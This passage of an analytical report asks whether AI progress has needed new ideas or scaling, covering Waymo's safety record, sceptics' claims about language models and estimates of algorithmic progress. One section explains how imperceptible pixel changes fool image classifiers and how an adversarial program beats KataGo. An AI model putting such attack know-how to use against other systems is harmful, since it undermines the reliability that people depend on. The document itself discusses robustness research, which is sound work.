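| Lyft | September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars within five years | Almost none in 2021 |
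| General Motors | November 2017 | Large-scale robotaxi service in 2019 | Public rides from 2022; GM stopped paying for them in 2024 |
| Waymo | March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars by about 2022, enough for a million rides a day | About 3,800 cars in May 2026 |
| Musk | April 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | A million unsupervised miles by September 2026 |

The optimists had some evidence. Six robot cars had finished a race through a mock city in 2007, and neural networks had become good at recognising objects by 2012. Google's cars were already driving on public roads with a person ready to take over.

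Demonstrations are weak evidence of safety, however, because even bad drivers rarely make serious mistakes. A car that makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles would complete about 99% of 100-mile demonstrations without trouble and would look finished. But human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have an injury crash only about once every 265,000 miles. If each of the car's mistakes injured someone, the car would be about 26 times as dangerous as a human driver in those cities.

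### What the sceptics said

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published forecasts with specific dates on 1 January 2018. He expected no driverless taxi service in a major American city before 2022, even one with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours. He expected no service that could pick people up anywhere within part of a city before 2032. He cited the endless odd situations on the road and the unwritten rules between drivers and pedestrians. These are grounds for expecting slow progress, but they don't identify a particular missing idea.

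The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus came closer to saying that driverless cars needed a conceptual breakthrough. He told *The Verge* in July 2018 that existing technology should be good enough if driving was mostly a matter of recognising familiar objects and following rules, but that deep learning would struggle if driving required dealing with surprises. In *Rebooting AI* (2019), he and Ernest Davis, one of the creators of the Winograd schema challenge, argued that AI would need common sense and a different approach from deep learning before people could trust it in unfamiliar situations.

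### Driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026 the service was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The next month Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five markets (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

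Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from the state regulator's published ride counts that Waymo gave about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September 2026. Waymo's remote staff helped a car about once every 200 miles, and its cars drove nearly half their miles that quarter without a passenger.

The service is still far from profitable. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

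Tesla is much further behind. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet had apparently just begun driving unsupervised. By September the company had announced a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). It opened in its seventh city, Fort Worth, in November (IT之家, 2026, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*). Waymo (2023) reported its first million in February 2023, so Tesla is about three and a half years behind by this measure. A million miles is too few for a safety comparison, since average human drivers would cause a serious injury only about once in five million miles.

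Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026, and publishes crash rates per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

In the first row, the company's cars had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The company takes its benchmark from police records of passenger cars on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault. People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the company raises the human injury rate to include them. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

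Waymo has an interest in these figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has independently checked its crash record for 2021 to 2024. For IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers read the companies' crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

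Insurance claims partly avoid the problem of unreported crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars. The reductions were almost as large compared with recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance.

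The injury rate has also held steady as the service has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that after 7.1 million miles, Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. After almost 40 times that distance, it had 82% fewer.

### A new idea or years of engineering?

Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) with detailed maps made in advance. Neural networks recognise objects and predict how other road users will move. All of these methods existed in 2015. Waymo's researchers later improved the predictions with the transformer, a neural network design that Google published in June 2017. But the first driverless trips cannot have depended on it, because Waymo was already running cars with nobody in the driver's seat on public roads around Phoenix that November.

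Over the next nine years, developers mostly worked on making the cars reliable in more places by collecting data, mapping streets, simulating dangerous situations and correcting faults. This is incremental engineering by this report's definition. Tesla instead used cameras and a neural network trained to imitate human driving, an approach researchers had first tried in the 1980s.

Musk was probably right that driving needed no conceptual breakthrough, at least for taxi services within chosen areas, but his date for Tesla was wrong by more than eight years. Someone can know that all the pieces exist without knowing how long it will take to make them work together in almost every situation.

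The sceptics' predicted dates were more accurate than the carmakers', but too cautious. Waymo's Phoenix service began about two years before the earliest date Brooks gave for a more limited service. By 2024 anyone in San Francisco could order a Waymo to most addresses, eight years before his earliest date for that. The cars still need remote help, which Brooks could raise as an objection, but remote staff normally advise the car in uncertain situations rather than drive it.

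A car that can drive itself anywhere, in any conditions, is a different milestone, and IIHS notes that none exists. Marcus's worry about surprises still has some force here. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus with its stop arm out, which new drivers are taught not to do. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update that December. More incidents with school buses occurred in Austin in January 2026, and the federal accident investigator, NTSB, began its own inquiry.

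In April 2026 an empty Waymo slowed down for a flooded road in Texas and then drove into it. According to the recall notice, quoted in ABC13's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), the cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect floodwater on faster roads. Reuters (2026) reports that Waymo's interim remedy was to restrict driving in bad weather and update its maps. These are sensible precautions, but they help the cars avoid floods without improving how they respond to one.

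### How a tiny change fools a classifier

Engineers can work through the rare situations on the road because nobody is inventing new ones to defeat them. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, are harder to make reliable because people can deliberately create pictures that fool them. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to see could make a classifier mislabel a picture.

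The attack uses nearly the same mathematics as training, except that the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes each pixel to increase the error.

CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, shows why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. Each picture is 32 pixels by 32 with three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The usual rule lets the attacker change each number by at most 8, a limit written as 8/255. Suppose that changing any one number by one step moves the classifier's score towards "dog" by only 0.001. Changing one number by eight steps then has almost no effect, but changing all 3,072 by eight steps, each in the direction that favours "dog", moves the score by about 25, which could easily turn a confident "cat" into a confident "dog".

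The main defence, *adversarial training*, dates from 2014. At each step the computer attacks its own training pictures and then trains the network to label the altered versions correctly. In symbols, it looks for parameters θ that give

the smallest average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where x is a picture, y its correct label, f the network with parameters θ, L the error, and δ any change within the bound. Finding a bad δ for every picture takes several extra calculations, which makes training roughly ten times as expensive.

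*Robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures that the network still gets right after an attack. The forecasters in Jacob Steinhardt's contest expected the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to reach 70.4% by June 2022, but it reached only about 66.6%. The overestimate was small, since a new method reached 70.69% early the next year. On MATH, by contrast, the forecast was too low by a factor of four.

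### Could scaling close the gap?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set out to learn whether more computing would solve the problem. They trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of computer-generated pictures, and fitted the error to a formula. With perfect training pictures it is

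L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and its training set grow. E stays the same however much anyone spends.

The researchers used the formula to choose better training settings, and their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time. They also used it to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly three million times the compute used to train GPT-3. That would take 25,000 of the fastest chips then available about 3,000 years. They concluded that progress would require more efficient training methods and better network designs.

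People did not score 100% either. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network. They averaged about 90% on the full set, assuming they would have got all the other pictures right. In 727 of the pictures, the attack had removed any clear sign of the original object, and had sometimes drawn something else. With those left out, the network scored 79% and people 96%. The comparison favours people, because the attacks were designed to fool the network. Three researchers are also a very small sample.

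This calculation resembles the estimate that MATH would need 10³⁵ parameters, which failed within a year once people changed the method. But Bartoldson and colleagues had much better data, from hundreds of runs across a wide range of sizes, and they tested the formula on runs they had not used to fit it. Progress was also slow afterwards. MeanSparse, a change made to trained networks, raised the record to 75.28% later in 2024.

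The claim that scaling alone would not be enough had therefore held up by the end of 2024, more than ten years after researchers first described the problem. The claim was about the methods of its time and is not evidence that a better method is far away.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose

Some Go programs are fragile even though they play better than people, so image classifiers may not be fragile just because they still see less well than people. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to exploit KataGo, a strong open-source program inspired by AlphaZero. Its main trick is to let KataGo form a ring around a small group of stones, and then to surround the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. A Go expert on the team learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

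KataGo's developer began adding positions of this kind to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the result along with two defences of their own:

| Defence | Against the original attack | Against newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding examples of the trick to KataGo's training | Never lost | Lost up to 92% of games |
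| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then a defender | Lost a few per cent of games | Lost up to 90% of games |
| Replacing the image-style network with a transformer | Still vulnerable | Still vulnerable |

The new attacks took little computing. The one that won 92% of games used only 8% as much as had gone into the defence. Most were variations on the ring, with a different shape or different stones inside, and a human beginner could handle them after a short explanation. In one entirely different attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. It played as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbade that.

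More thinking time helped KataGo, but not enough to stop the attacks. KataGo plays better than any human when it examines 64 positions a move. When it examined 65,536, about a thousand times as many, an attacker still beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that trains only against itself never faces an opponent that plays like this. They think a robust Go program may be possible but would probably need significant design changes.

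### Average and worst-case performance

Scaling affects average and worst-case performance differently. Networks on CIFAR-10 get nearly every ordinary picture right, and KataGo became far stronger than any person, yet both kept failing against opponents who looked for their weaknesses. A system's average performance improves when it handles common cases better, but its worst-case performance improves only when nobody can find a case it handles badly, and each retrained network gives the attacker a new target to search. Scaling improves both, but to different degrees. Larger networks resisted more of the attacks on pictures, and more search made KataGo harder to beat. OpenAI researchers also found in early 2025 that many attacks on reasoning models worked less often when the models thought for longer.

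Driverless cars fall between the two. Unlike adversarial images, hazards such as floods aren't designed to fool the car, so a company can reduce rare failures by driving more miles and fixing what goes wrong. That was enough to make Waymo's cars much safer than human drivers on average, although they sometimes did things no sensible driver would do. This can satisfy a regulator who demands fewer injuries, but requiring that a car never pass a stopped school bus is a much harder test. The claims in this section that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs have lasted longest when they were about tests of that harder kind.

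## Current claims that large language models lack an essential idea

Many researchers still think that building bigger language models will not be enough to reach human-level intelligence, and some name what they think is missing. It is too early to say who is right, but we can ask how each proposed addition is supposed to help and what result would refute the claim.

### World models

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 and co-founded the start-up AMI Labs, has made the best-known such claim. *AMI not AGI?*, a Language Log blog post, quotes him as saying in May 2025 that we won't get to human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs".

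LeCun thinks language models lack a *world model*, which predicts how the physical world will change after an action. In a lecture covered by Brown University (2026), he explained that a machine could use these predictions to plan. Suppose a robot has to slide a cup 10 centimetres along a table. It runs three possible pushes through its world model, which predicts that they would move the cup 4, 9 and 15 centimetres. The robot makes the second push, checks where the cup ended up, and plans again.

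A language model can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree are unpredictable. LeCun's networks therefore predict a compressed summary of the scene. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which he worked on, was trained on over a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data.

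IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports on a talk LeCun gave in Seoul in October. He agreed that language models are good at programming and mathematics, but said most of the real world is much harder to predict than text. As evidence, he pointed out that no robot can do a task without training and no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. These gaps are real, but they don't show that a world model would close them.

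In his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun also estimated that a large language model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, while a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, or 50 times as much. The comparison is rough, because much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and people born blind learn to reason normally. According to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), LeCun was still arguing in November that training on text alone could never produce human-level intelligence. That narrow claim may never be tested, because the leading developers now train on images too.

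The best evidence against LeCun in 2026 is probably GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3. It learned what its actions did in unfamiliar games and used that to win, which is the purpose of a world model. But those games have tidy grids and fixed rules, and LeCun's complaint is about messier data. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him as calling language models "completely useless, essentially" for signals from video and industrial sensors. A language model that could run a household robot would be strong evidence against him, though if its developers had trained it on enough video, he could reply that it had learned a world model.

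### Rules and experience

Gary Marcus thinks neural networks need to be combined with *symbolic* methods, in which a program applies explicit rules to variables. For example, the rule "output equals input" works for any number. In the 1990s Marcus trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. It failed on odd numbers because none of its training examples ended in 1. He concluded that such networks generalise mainly to cases like those in their training data.

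Language models now routinely run code, and the Riemann proof was written in Lean. Marcus argued in July 2025 that models using such tools had vindicated him. But the language models that reached gold-medal standard at that month's olympiad wrote their proofs in English without a proof checker, so they did not need explicit symbolic tools. A neural network that reasoned reliably about unfamiliar problems without such tools would refute his general claim, but people would first have to agree on what "reliably" means.

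Marcus has also bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI will manage fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. The bet tests his prediction about timing but not his claim that AI needs symbolic methods, because Brundage could win it with a system that used symbolic tools.

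Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", thinks large language models lack the ability to learn from experience. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn what a person would say, not what will happen. A model can describe how to light a stove, but its parameters stay the same if the stove fails to light. Sutton added that predicting text gives a model no real goal, so nothing makes one action better than another. He expects systems that learn from the results of their own actions to overtake language models.

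Reasoning training partly answers this objection because it rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Its success could count as evidence for Sutton, since learning from results helped so much, or against him, since the successful models all started from human text, which he doubts is a good starting point. AlphaGo Zero supports him because it surpassed AlphaGo without using human games, but no general system has yet done the same. His claim would be wrong if systems that start from text stayed ahead even when their rivals had plenty of experience to learn from.

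### Continual learning

The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models lack it. Someone can spend an hour explaining a project to a model and find that it remembers nothing in the next conversation.

This happens because the parameters, or weights, that a model uses to calculate its answers stay fixed after its developers release it. Developers could keep training the model on its conversations, but few conversations come with a correct answer or a score to train on. New training can also damage old skills, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Because millions of people share the same weights, one user's secrets or deliberate falsehoods could affect everyone else's answers.

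A model can still use whatever is in its *context window*, the text it can process at once. An assistant with a long window can read and follow a company's manual. If the conversation gets too long for the window, software can store notes and bring back the relevant ones later. This can help a lot, as OpenAI's memory features did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, doubts that notes and long contexts are enough for continual learning. His *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. AlphaZero built new knowledge by changing its weights as it went from random moves to superhuman play. Byrnes argues that no system of notes could give a 15-year-old the abilities of a 35-year-old expert.

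Byrnes proposes an experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) and everything that depends on it from a model's training text, then put linear algebra textbooks in the trained model's context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

His reason is that a model passes text through a fixed number of layers, each of which can build only on the layers before it. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A student learns these one at a time over several weeks, and her brain changes as she goes. Because the model's weights never change, it has to work through the whole chain within its fixed number of layers every time it produces a word.

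The post's title refers to a related argument about whether language models, which learn by imitating text, could also learn to imitate a learner. Suppose developers train a transformer to predict another program's moves as that program learns the video game *Breakout* over a million rounds, then freeze the transformer's weights. The transformer may copy a beginner or an expert well. But to keep improving as the program did, it would have to reproduce, with fixed weights, the effect of millions of changes to the other program's weights.

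An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could discover the program's learning rule and run it. Byrnes thinks a real transformer cannot, and that the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to carry them out. In that case, the learning comes from the code that changes the weights, not from imitation. He suggests testing this by stopping the recording before the program has finished improving and seeing whether the imitator goes on to outperform everything in the recording.

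In the comments, one reader replied that reasoning models can get around the limit on layers by writing. Once the later layers have worked out what a matrix is, the model can write an explanation, and the early layers can start from that explanation when the model produces the next word. The reader added that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that it can use especially easily. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that a model's own notes only add more text of the same kind. They disagree about whether any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model well enough for it to make progress, and nobody has tested this.

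Another reader pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, a method that the Japanese company Sakana AI published in February 2026. It is based on LoRA, an older technique that leaves a model's original weights alone and adds a small correction. Sakana trained a second network to read a document and immediately produce such a correction. Byrnes called the idea cool but said it was not real continual learning, by which he means the ability to develop whole new ways of thinking.

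The mathematics of autumn 2026 is the strongest evidence against Byrnes, who had cited mathematicians' view that language models were not producing useful new concepts. Claude's chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof makes that view harder to defend, as does the very long series of new results, building on each other, that the proof required. But theta lifts were already known, and a mathematician helped choose the direction. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes in his November essay on AI research, sees very little evidence that AI can "find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry".

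Evidence from ordinary work is more limited, partly because most benchmarks are not designed to measure learning. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, complains that researchers discuss how smart agents are but not how much they learn.

### Ideas without a name

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that language models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who wins programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice but goes on to have a worse career than a classmate who did nearly as well after 100 hours. He thought that a 100-fold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He had ideas about what was missing but would not discuss them publicly. He expected AI that learns as well as people in five to 20 years.

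GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are some evidence against his view, because the model, using those memory features, usually learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median person. A model that could learn a job with as little practice as a new employee needs would be much stronger evidence.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, guessed in 2025 that AGI would probably need one or two more breakthroughs as important as the transformer or AlphaGo. He suggested they might be needed in areas such as continual learning and memory, but thought scaling might turn out to be enough. He put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%, so he evidently doesn't think a missing idea means a long wait. His colleagues Genewein, Franklin and others (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that progress could continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, or that current methods could reach their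 limits by then.

### What 76% of researchers agreed with

People often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence as evidence that most experts agree with the sceptics. The association surveyed 475 people, about 20% of them students, for AAAI (2025), its report on the future of the field. It reported that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

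The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other physical AI. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, which is close to Marcus's position.

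The statement about scaling gives no timeframe, so respondents could agree with it whether they expected a crucial idea the following year or in a century. They could also agree whether they thought the missing ingredient was a conceptual breakthrough or a new combination of known methods. The panel did its study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning training was very new, so some respondents may not have counted it as a current approach.

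In surveys that ask for dates, though, forecasts have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the latest large survey of AI researchers had a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey one year before. The two surveys covered different people, but someone could consistently doubt that scaling will be enough and still expect AGI sooner.

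### A missing ability and an early date

Patel argued for over a year that language models were held back because they could not learn on the job, and in an interview with the Limitless Podcast he gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. He changed his mind in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

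He still thinks the missing ability matters. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But he now expects AI to find the improvements it needs.

Patel's main evidence is mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high-school contests to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. He accepts Ord's point that AI is better at proofs than at new theories, but argues that this matters less in AI research, because companies mainly care whether a method works. Many useful ideas are also combinations of older ones. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier from existing knowledge. If the missing ideas are also combinations of older ones, AI systems that can test huge numbers of combinations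 may find them quickly.

This argument depends on how easy it is to check results in AI research. A program can measure within hours whether a change makes a small model train faster, but finding out whether a model gets better at a job over six months could take six months. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Reasoning training would produce such a gap, because it needs checkable answers to reward. Better ways of judging open-ended work might close the gap, or closing it might require a new idea. The three researchers expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on change in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities.

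Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait than Patel does, but not because he thinks an essential idea is missing. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that AI researchers with fixed computing power and data could speed up progress as much as Patel expects.

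Erdil's forecasts have also moved earlier. In 2025 he recorded a podcast episode with Tamay Besiroglu called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, though "AGI" in the title may not mean full automation. He now predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online games store, and robots will be able to fold laundry at about human speed. The laundry prediction would also test LeCun's claim, if a language model controls the robot.

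### Which claims could fail?

| Author | Made | Missing ingredient | Test the author has named | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 2025–26 | World model | Cars that drive anywhere; robots that need no training for a task | A language model does either without a separate world model |
| Marcus | 2019 onwards | Explicit rules and variables | Ten tasks by the end of 2027 (tests the date only) | A network reasons reliably about unfamiliar problems without symbolic tools |
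| Sutton | 2025 | Goals and learning from experience | None | Systems that start from human text stay ahead of those that don't |
| Byrnes | 2026 | Learning that keeps changing the weights | Linear algebra from textbooks | A model passes that test with fixed weights |
| Sutskever | 2025 | Human-like generalisation | None | A scaled-up model learns new jobs with as little practice as people |
| Hassabis | 2025 | Probably one or two unspecified breakthroughs | None | Developers build AGI with methods public in 2025 |

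By this report's definition, LeCun, Marcus and Sutton are not forecasting a conceptual breakthrough. World models, symbolic programs and reinforcement learning were all published long before 2025, so success with any of them might come from a new combination of existing ideas or from scaling. Even if the three are right that language models are not enough, a company could build what they recommend without a new idea. Byrnes and Sutskever are more clearly waiting for something that nobody has published.

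Byrnes's claim is the most precise, and comparable to the best of the earlier ones. Like Levesque with his Winograd schemas and Chollet with his puzzles, he names a task and explains why existing systems should fail at it. His experiment would be hard to run, because linear algebra appears throughout modern science and computing. Hassabis has suggested a similar test for AGI, training a model only on what physicists knew in about 1900 and seeing whether it comes up with relativity. A pass would not show whether reaching AGI had required a breakthrough.

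LeCun's 2022 claim was more precise, and his example of the object on the table failed within months. His newer claim is harder to disprove, largely because of the word "just". Developers already add reasoning training, images and tools to language models, so even if one reached human level, he could say that they had not just scaled it up. Almost no result could disprove Hassabis's estimate. If AGI arrives, people will be able to find one or two important ideas in its history, and if it doesn't, those ideas may not have been found yet.

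In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains about sceptics who set a new test after each success. He recalls that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have accepted AI solving a Millennium Prize problem as a sign that it was time to panic. His complaint is fair when someone abandons a test they had proposed. It applies less to Byrnes, whose experiment nobody has tried, or to LeCun, since the cars and robots he describes still don't exist.

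## How much of AI progress came from new ideas and how much from computing power

Each milestone so far combined ideas, data and computing power in different proportions, which were often hard to judge because nobody had built a version with a different mix for comparison. Some researchers have tried to measure the proportions across a whole field. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a long logical formula true. The experimenters ran solvers from 2019 on computers from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so 20 years of better methods helped about as much as 20 years of better hardware.

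Nobody can repeat this with language models, because a computer from 1999 could not train one. Researchers instead estimate how much computing the better methods have saved.

### Effective compute

*Effective compute* combines the two sources of progress in one number:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of methods

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods, which equals 1 in a chosen reference year. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold. The new model should be as good as one trained with last year's methods on 12 times last year's compute. Because the two factors multiply, people usually divide the credit on a logarithmic scale. In this example, computing accounts for log 4 / log 12, or 56%, of the progress, and methods account for 44%.

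Estimating the efficiency requires a measure of performance that stays the same for years. For language models this is usually the *loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment of text that came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it 50% would have 0.69. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss.

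Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or another standard collection of text. They started with a formula like the one for adversarial images, in which loss falls as parameters (N) and training data (D) grow, and added the passage of time:

L = A/(N × eᵃᵗ)^α + B/(D × eᵇᵗ)^β

Here t is the number of years since the reference year, and a and b measure how fast better methods increase what a model gains from each parameter and each piece of text. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that was among the best at predicting the performance of models left out of the fit.

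The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Over nine years, methods became about 22,000 times as efficient, while training compute grew about a millionfold. Together, these gains increased effective compute about 22 billion times, and training compute accounted for slightly less than two-thirds of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

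A second calculation attributes a larger share of the progress to computing power. It averages how much each factor lowered the loss across every order in which the factors could be added. On this measure, 60% to 95% of the improvement came from larger models and more data, and 5% to 40% came from better methods. Better methods accounted for about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, but only 7% between an early transformer and GPT-3.

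These estimates are rough because developers tended to adopt new methods and increase computing power at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. No comparison in the data shows a saving close to 22,000-fold. The study also leaves out everything developers do after a model has learned to predict text, including reasoning training.

### Testing the innovations one by one

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computing the older version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM (the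 most common recurrent network before it), cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Including published estimates for innovations the team did not test still left the total below 100.

Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers increased the compute. An LSTM's loss falls more slowly than a transformer's as training compute grows, so the gap widens. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the trend to the training budgets of 2017 gives a figure of about 77 times.

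The second big gain came from dividing compute better between parameters and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later DeepMind researchers trained a model called Chinchilla and showed that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate. A common rule of thumb from that work is 20 fragments of text per parameter. By that rule, OpenAI should have spent GPT-3's compute on a model less than a third as large, trained on more than three times as much text.

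This is how Gundlach's team divides the gain at the training budgets of 2023:

| Innovation | Compute saved | Share of the gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better division between parameters and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. It also depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. More careful tuning might improve the LSTM. But the top two rows still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference between the two trends by 25%.

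Some progress also came from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public training texts and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Most of the improvement in text came from collecting more web pages and filtering them better, which is scaling and incremental engineering. Patel and Han warn that filtering may help large models less. They also think model design still mattered, mainly because it kept very large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, which let developers use more compute.

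### Why ideas and scaling are hard to separate

Even if nobody had published another idea after the transformer, its advantage over the LSTM would have grown several-fold by 2023 because developers were spending more on training. Anyone who compared each year's best model with an LSTM would have reported steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with *mixture of experts*, a design in which only part of the network processes each fragment of text. A series of ever larger models of this type seems to become 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, even though it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

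*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the usual formula, which multiplies methods by computing power, is misspecified. It considers an extreme alternative in which the scarcer of the two limits progress. A developer short of either ideas or computing power would then gain nothing from having more of the other.

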